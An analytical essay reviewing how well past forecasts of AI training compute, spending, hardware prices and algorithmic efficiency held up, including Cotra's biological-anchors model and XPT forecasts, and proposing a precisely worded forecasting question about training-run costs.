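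Training compute fell below the projected path much sooner than the budget limit would have forced it to. The trend projected a run of about 9×10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first known run above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025. By September 2026, the trend would have projected a run with more than 15,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, and suspected that it already had. They were less accurate in expecting progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on "massive increases in compute usage". Compute kept growing exponentially, but at a slower rate. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, compute still supplies about 59% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described both slower growth in compute and weakening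 demand for the largest models, but only the slower growth matches what happened next.

In one of their examples, they defined GPT-4 in advance as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, needing at least 3.9×10^25 FLOP and costing about $200 million. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, at an amortised cost of about $40 million. The fivefold gap in cost is the product of a 1.9× gap in compute and a 2.7× gap in price per FLOP. Most of the price gap comes from comparing a rental cost with an amortised one. Cloud rents average about twice the amortised cost, so pricing the real model at those rents reduces the price gap to roughly 1.3×.

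### The biological-anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system might take, using comparisons with the human brain, evolution and other biological "anchors". She then asked when a developer could afford that much:

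affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

Her best guess was a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, which was also her median date for transformative AI.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar assumes that the most expensive run will cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending will then double every 2.5 years on average. She also assumes that the price of computing will halve every 2.5 years and that better methods will halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years.

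In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar for 2025 to 3.8×10^18. Her original reference chip was out of date, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and utilisation had improved from a third to about half. Together, these revisions multiply FLOP per dollar by 6 to 14. Only part of that increase reflects better technology, because the discounts had existed all along.

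In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on shorter tasks, and faster progress than she had expected. She moved the date earlier even though she had become less confident that a $1 billion training run would happen by 2025.

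Grok 4, from July 2025, provides a rough test of the 2025 inputs. The table estimates its cost in two ways, both at 40% utilisation, and compares the model with Cotra's original spending figure and her revised price figure.

| | Cotra, for 2025 | Grok 4, amortised over five years | Grok 4, one-year contract rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 | 1.25×10^18 | 8.4×10^17 |
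| Training compute, FLOP | 3.8×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |

Cotra's figures imply 7.6 times too much compute. The costing method changes how much of this error comes from the spending and price assumptions, but not the total. With amortised costs, spending accounts for a factor of 2.5 and price for a factor of 3.0. With rental costs, the factors are 1.7 and 4.5.

The price error also depends on utilisation. An H100 module bought for $26,000 and used for 90% of five years at 50% utilisation provides 2.7×10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of energy and the rest of the server. That is much closer to Cotra's figure. Cotra also thought the most expensive run would probably be one its developer hadn't released, so an undisclosed run could reduce the spending error.

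The efficiency assumption was wrong in the other direction, and by much more. Cotra's halving times imply a gain of about 3× to 6× over the five years from 2020. At 3× a year, the actual gain was 243×, which is 43 to 90 times the gain she assumed. The errors partly cancel, so her forecast of effective compute in 2025 was about 6 to 12 times too low.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also identifies efficiency as the main error. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Even at the study's rate, efficiency would have improved only about 13× in five years. Efficiency improved more slowly on this old and fairly easy task than at the frontier.

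Alexander probably understates how much faster effective compute grew than Cotra expected. He writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6× a year and that actual growth was 10.7×. But 3.6× is also his figure for actual growth in physical compute, and Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to only about 2.3× a year.

He describes Cotra's spending assumption as fairly close, which is reasonable for the level in 2025, but her growth rate after that is much harder to judge. If costs double every 2.5 years, as she assumes, a $1 billion run in 2025 becomes a $4 billion run by 2030. If they instead grow from Grok 4's $400 million at the recent rate of 3.5× a year, a run would cost $210 billion by then. That would be more than a quarter of what the four largest US cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, so the recent trend may soon meet the same sort of limit that Lohn and Musser described.

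Professional forecasters did worse on spending. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people about AI and other global risks, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4's amortised cost passed that within five months of the tournament's end. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years from 2024, and putting their forecasts into Cotra's model moved its median date to about 2090. They came closer than Cotra on efficiency, forecasting a halving time of 1.6 years, although the question covered only image classification.

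The accuracy of the model's inputs is weak evidence of whether its final date is right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander had argued in his review that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Nobody can settle how much compute is needed until someone builds such a system. Correcting the growth rates moves up the forecast date for reaching any given amount of compute, but doesn't show that the amount is enough for human-level AI.

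### When training runs stop getting longer

Some newer forecasts start from a likely slowdown, such as an end to the growth in the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Based on 38 frontier language models, it expects runs to reach their longest worthwhile length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

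The limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a developer must finish by a certain date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. Starting a month earlier gives it another month of computing but commits it to older technology. If technology improves by a factor g a year, the best length is

longest worthwhile run = 1 / ln(g) years

Epoch AI uses improvement rates of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× a year for hardware, so g is about 4.05 and the limit on run length is 8.6 months. If hardware stopped improving, the limit would rise to 10.9 months, because waiting would bring less benefit. If algorithms improved 6× a year, it would fall to 5.7 months. A period of high chip prices could therefore make longer runs both worthwhile and more expensive.

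If training time stopped growing by 1.4× a year, annual growth in compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6×. If we instead remove a third of the logarithmic growth, which is training time's share since 2018, compute would grow 2.9× a year. After three years at these rates, the largest run would be between 20% and 37% of the size the old trend predicts.

Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters or spreading a run across several sites. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the assumption behind the limit. The estimate is best read as a warning that one source of growth will run out.

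### What slower compute growth would do to AI agents

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go from compute to capability. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

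F can be any smooth function. λ measures how much research benefits from extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation describes the long run, after efficiency has settled into steady growth.

Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments also take constant shares of the total, the two equations reduce to

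growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute

where growth is logarithmic and c is constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in training compute alone raises the horizon by about 0.45%. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, c is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. Ten times the research compute then gives a horizon about 7.7 times as long, with roughly half of the logarithmic gain coming through better algorithms.

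Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

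A test of part of the forecasting model used two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use much the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for inefficient training. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and gains flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for that flattening lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the size of the delay is much less certain than its direction.

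The result depends mainly on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If researchers matter too, the effect is weaker. When an appendix includes human staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI agents could increase research labour much faster, and if effective labour grew 10× a year, the same formula would give a cut of only about a third. This is a practical concern because Epoch AI found that coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling every month, although those agents also need compute.

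*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, makes a less mechanical forecast, in which compute limits slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the loss. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Alexander's review identifies a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when models began using more compute to answer each question. If the bend is real, horizon growth wasn't constant over the period that Whitfill and colleagues used, and c may not be constant either.

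To convert OpenAI's planned spending into FLOP, the forecast also assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If that rate is 1.4× a year and higher prices cancel one year's improvement, compute ends up 29% lower and the time horizon about 26% shorter, which is a three-month delay at the old doubling time of seven months. The same loss would cause a longer delay after 2028, when the horizon would be growing more slowly.

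### How much training would be profitable

Developers will keep increasing their spending only if they expect revenue to cover it. Hao and Merrill calculate how fast a profit-maximising company should raise its training budget as hardware and algorithms improve. Their answer depends on γ (gamma), which describes how quickly customers lose interest in further quality. At γ = −1, each equal gain in quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay, while at γ = 0 quality has to double each time to add a fixed amount.

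With hardware efficiency growing 1.37× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, they find that profitable training expenditure could grow by at most 4.11× a year at γ = 0 and 7.59× at γ = −1. Based on Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year, they conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable unless γ is about −0.77 or lower. A γ that low would mean customers' willingness to pay keeps rising almost in step with quality.

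But the comparison mixes units, because the paper's limits are for spending in dollars and the 5× is growth in FLOP. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, below even the 4.11× limit. Using 3.5× in the paper's general formula moves the break-even γ to about −0.60, and replacing 1.37× with Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49× moves it to about −0.54. If hardware stopped improving, it would be about −0.85. The case that developers are overspending is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, but it gets stronger if the price rises of 2026 last.

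The limits are also rough. With the stated inputs, the formula gives about 8.6× at γ = −1 instead of 7.59×. The limit at γ = 0 comes from a separate, looser calculation, since the general formula gives only about 1.4× as γ approaches zero. A growth rate below 4.11× could therefore still be unprofitable. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival may also spend more than the monopolist in the model.

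### Writing a question that has one answer

The question "Will a training run cost more than $1 billion by the end of 2027?" leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. The table applies six definitions of cost to a run the size of Grok 4, using the H100 prices and 40% utilisation from earlier calculations. The last column is for an imaginary forecaster whose median for the largest known run by the deadline is 1.2×10^27 FLOP, with a 90% range of 4.8×10^26 to 3×10^27.

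| Definition of cost | Cost of 5×10^26 FLOP | FLOP for $1 billion | Forecaster's chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised over five years | $400 million | 1.25×10^27 | 47% |
| Amortised over three years | $640 million | 7.8×10^26 | 78% |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $600 million | 8.4×10^26 | 74% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $830 million | 6.0×10^26 | 89% |
| Spot rent, late November 2026 | $1.04 billion | 4.8×10^26 | 95% |
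| Buying all the chips for a 90-day run | $6.6 billion | 7.6×10^25 | Over 99% |

The same belief about compute gives probabilities from 47% to near certainty, depending on the definition. Under the last two definitions, Grok 4 had already passed $1 billion before the question was asked.

Changing the number format can reverse the answer again. If a developer did the same 5×10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of the H100's 8-bit peak, the spot cost would fall from $1.04 billion to about $690 million. Inflation can also change the answer when the cost is near the threshold. If prices rise 3% a year, a run that costs $1.05 billion in 2027 costs about $990 million in 2025 dollars.

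The XPT shows that forecasters can misread such details. Its hardware question asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra used the discounted prices that large companies pay. This difference accounts for about 40–65% of the gap, on a log scale, between the XPT and Cotra forecasts of FLOP per dollar. The spending question included unreleased models, but the superforecasters' written arguments didn't mention them, and Hadshar couldn't tell whether the forecasters had noticed the rule.

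A better version would be: "Will the amortised cost of any single training run completed by 31 December 2027 exceed $1 billion in 2025 US dollars, according to Epoch AI's central estimate on 30 June 2028?" It would need these rules:

- **Costing method:** Spread the purchase price of the servers over five years at 90% use, and add energy. Include pre-training and reinforcement learning for one model, but leave out staff, experiments and failed runs.
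- **Price date:** Use server prices from the month the run began.
- **Dollar year:** Convert to 2025 dollars with the US consumer price index.
- **Number format:** Calculate chip-hours from the dense peak speed of each format the developer used. If the format is unknown, assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.
- **Source:** If Epoch AI publishes a FLOP estimate but no cost on this basis, apply the rules above to its FLOP figure. If it has no estimate for any run completed after 2026, cancel the question.

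The six-month gap after the deadline gives Epoch AI time to estimate the latest runs. Cancelling the question if there are no estimates avoids treating secrecy as evidence of low spending. The estimates may still be off by a factor of three, so forecasters are predicting a published figure as well as the run itself.

It also helps to ask separately, alongside the main question, about the FLOP in the largest run and the rent on a named chip. Suppose a forecaster expects a run of 10^27 FLOP at the October 2025 contract rate, which works out to about $600 million per 5×10^26 FLOP, or $1.2 billion for the run. If the actual run uses half as much compute at twice the rent, the rental cost will match the forecast, and the forecaster will need the separate questions to find that both inputs were wrong.
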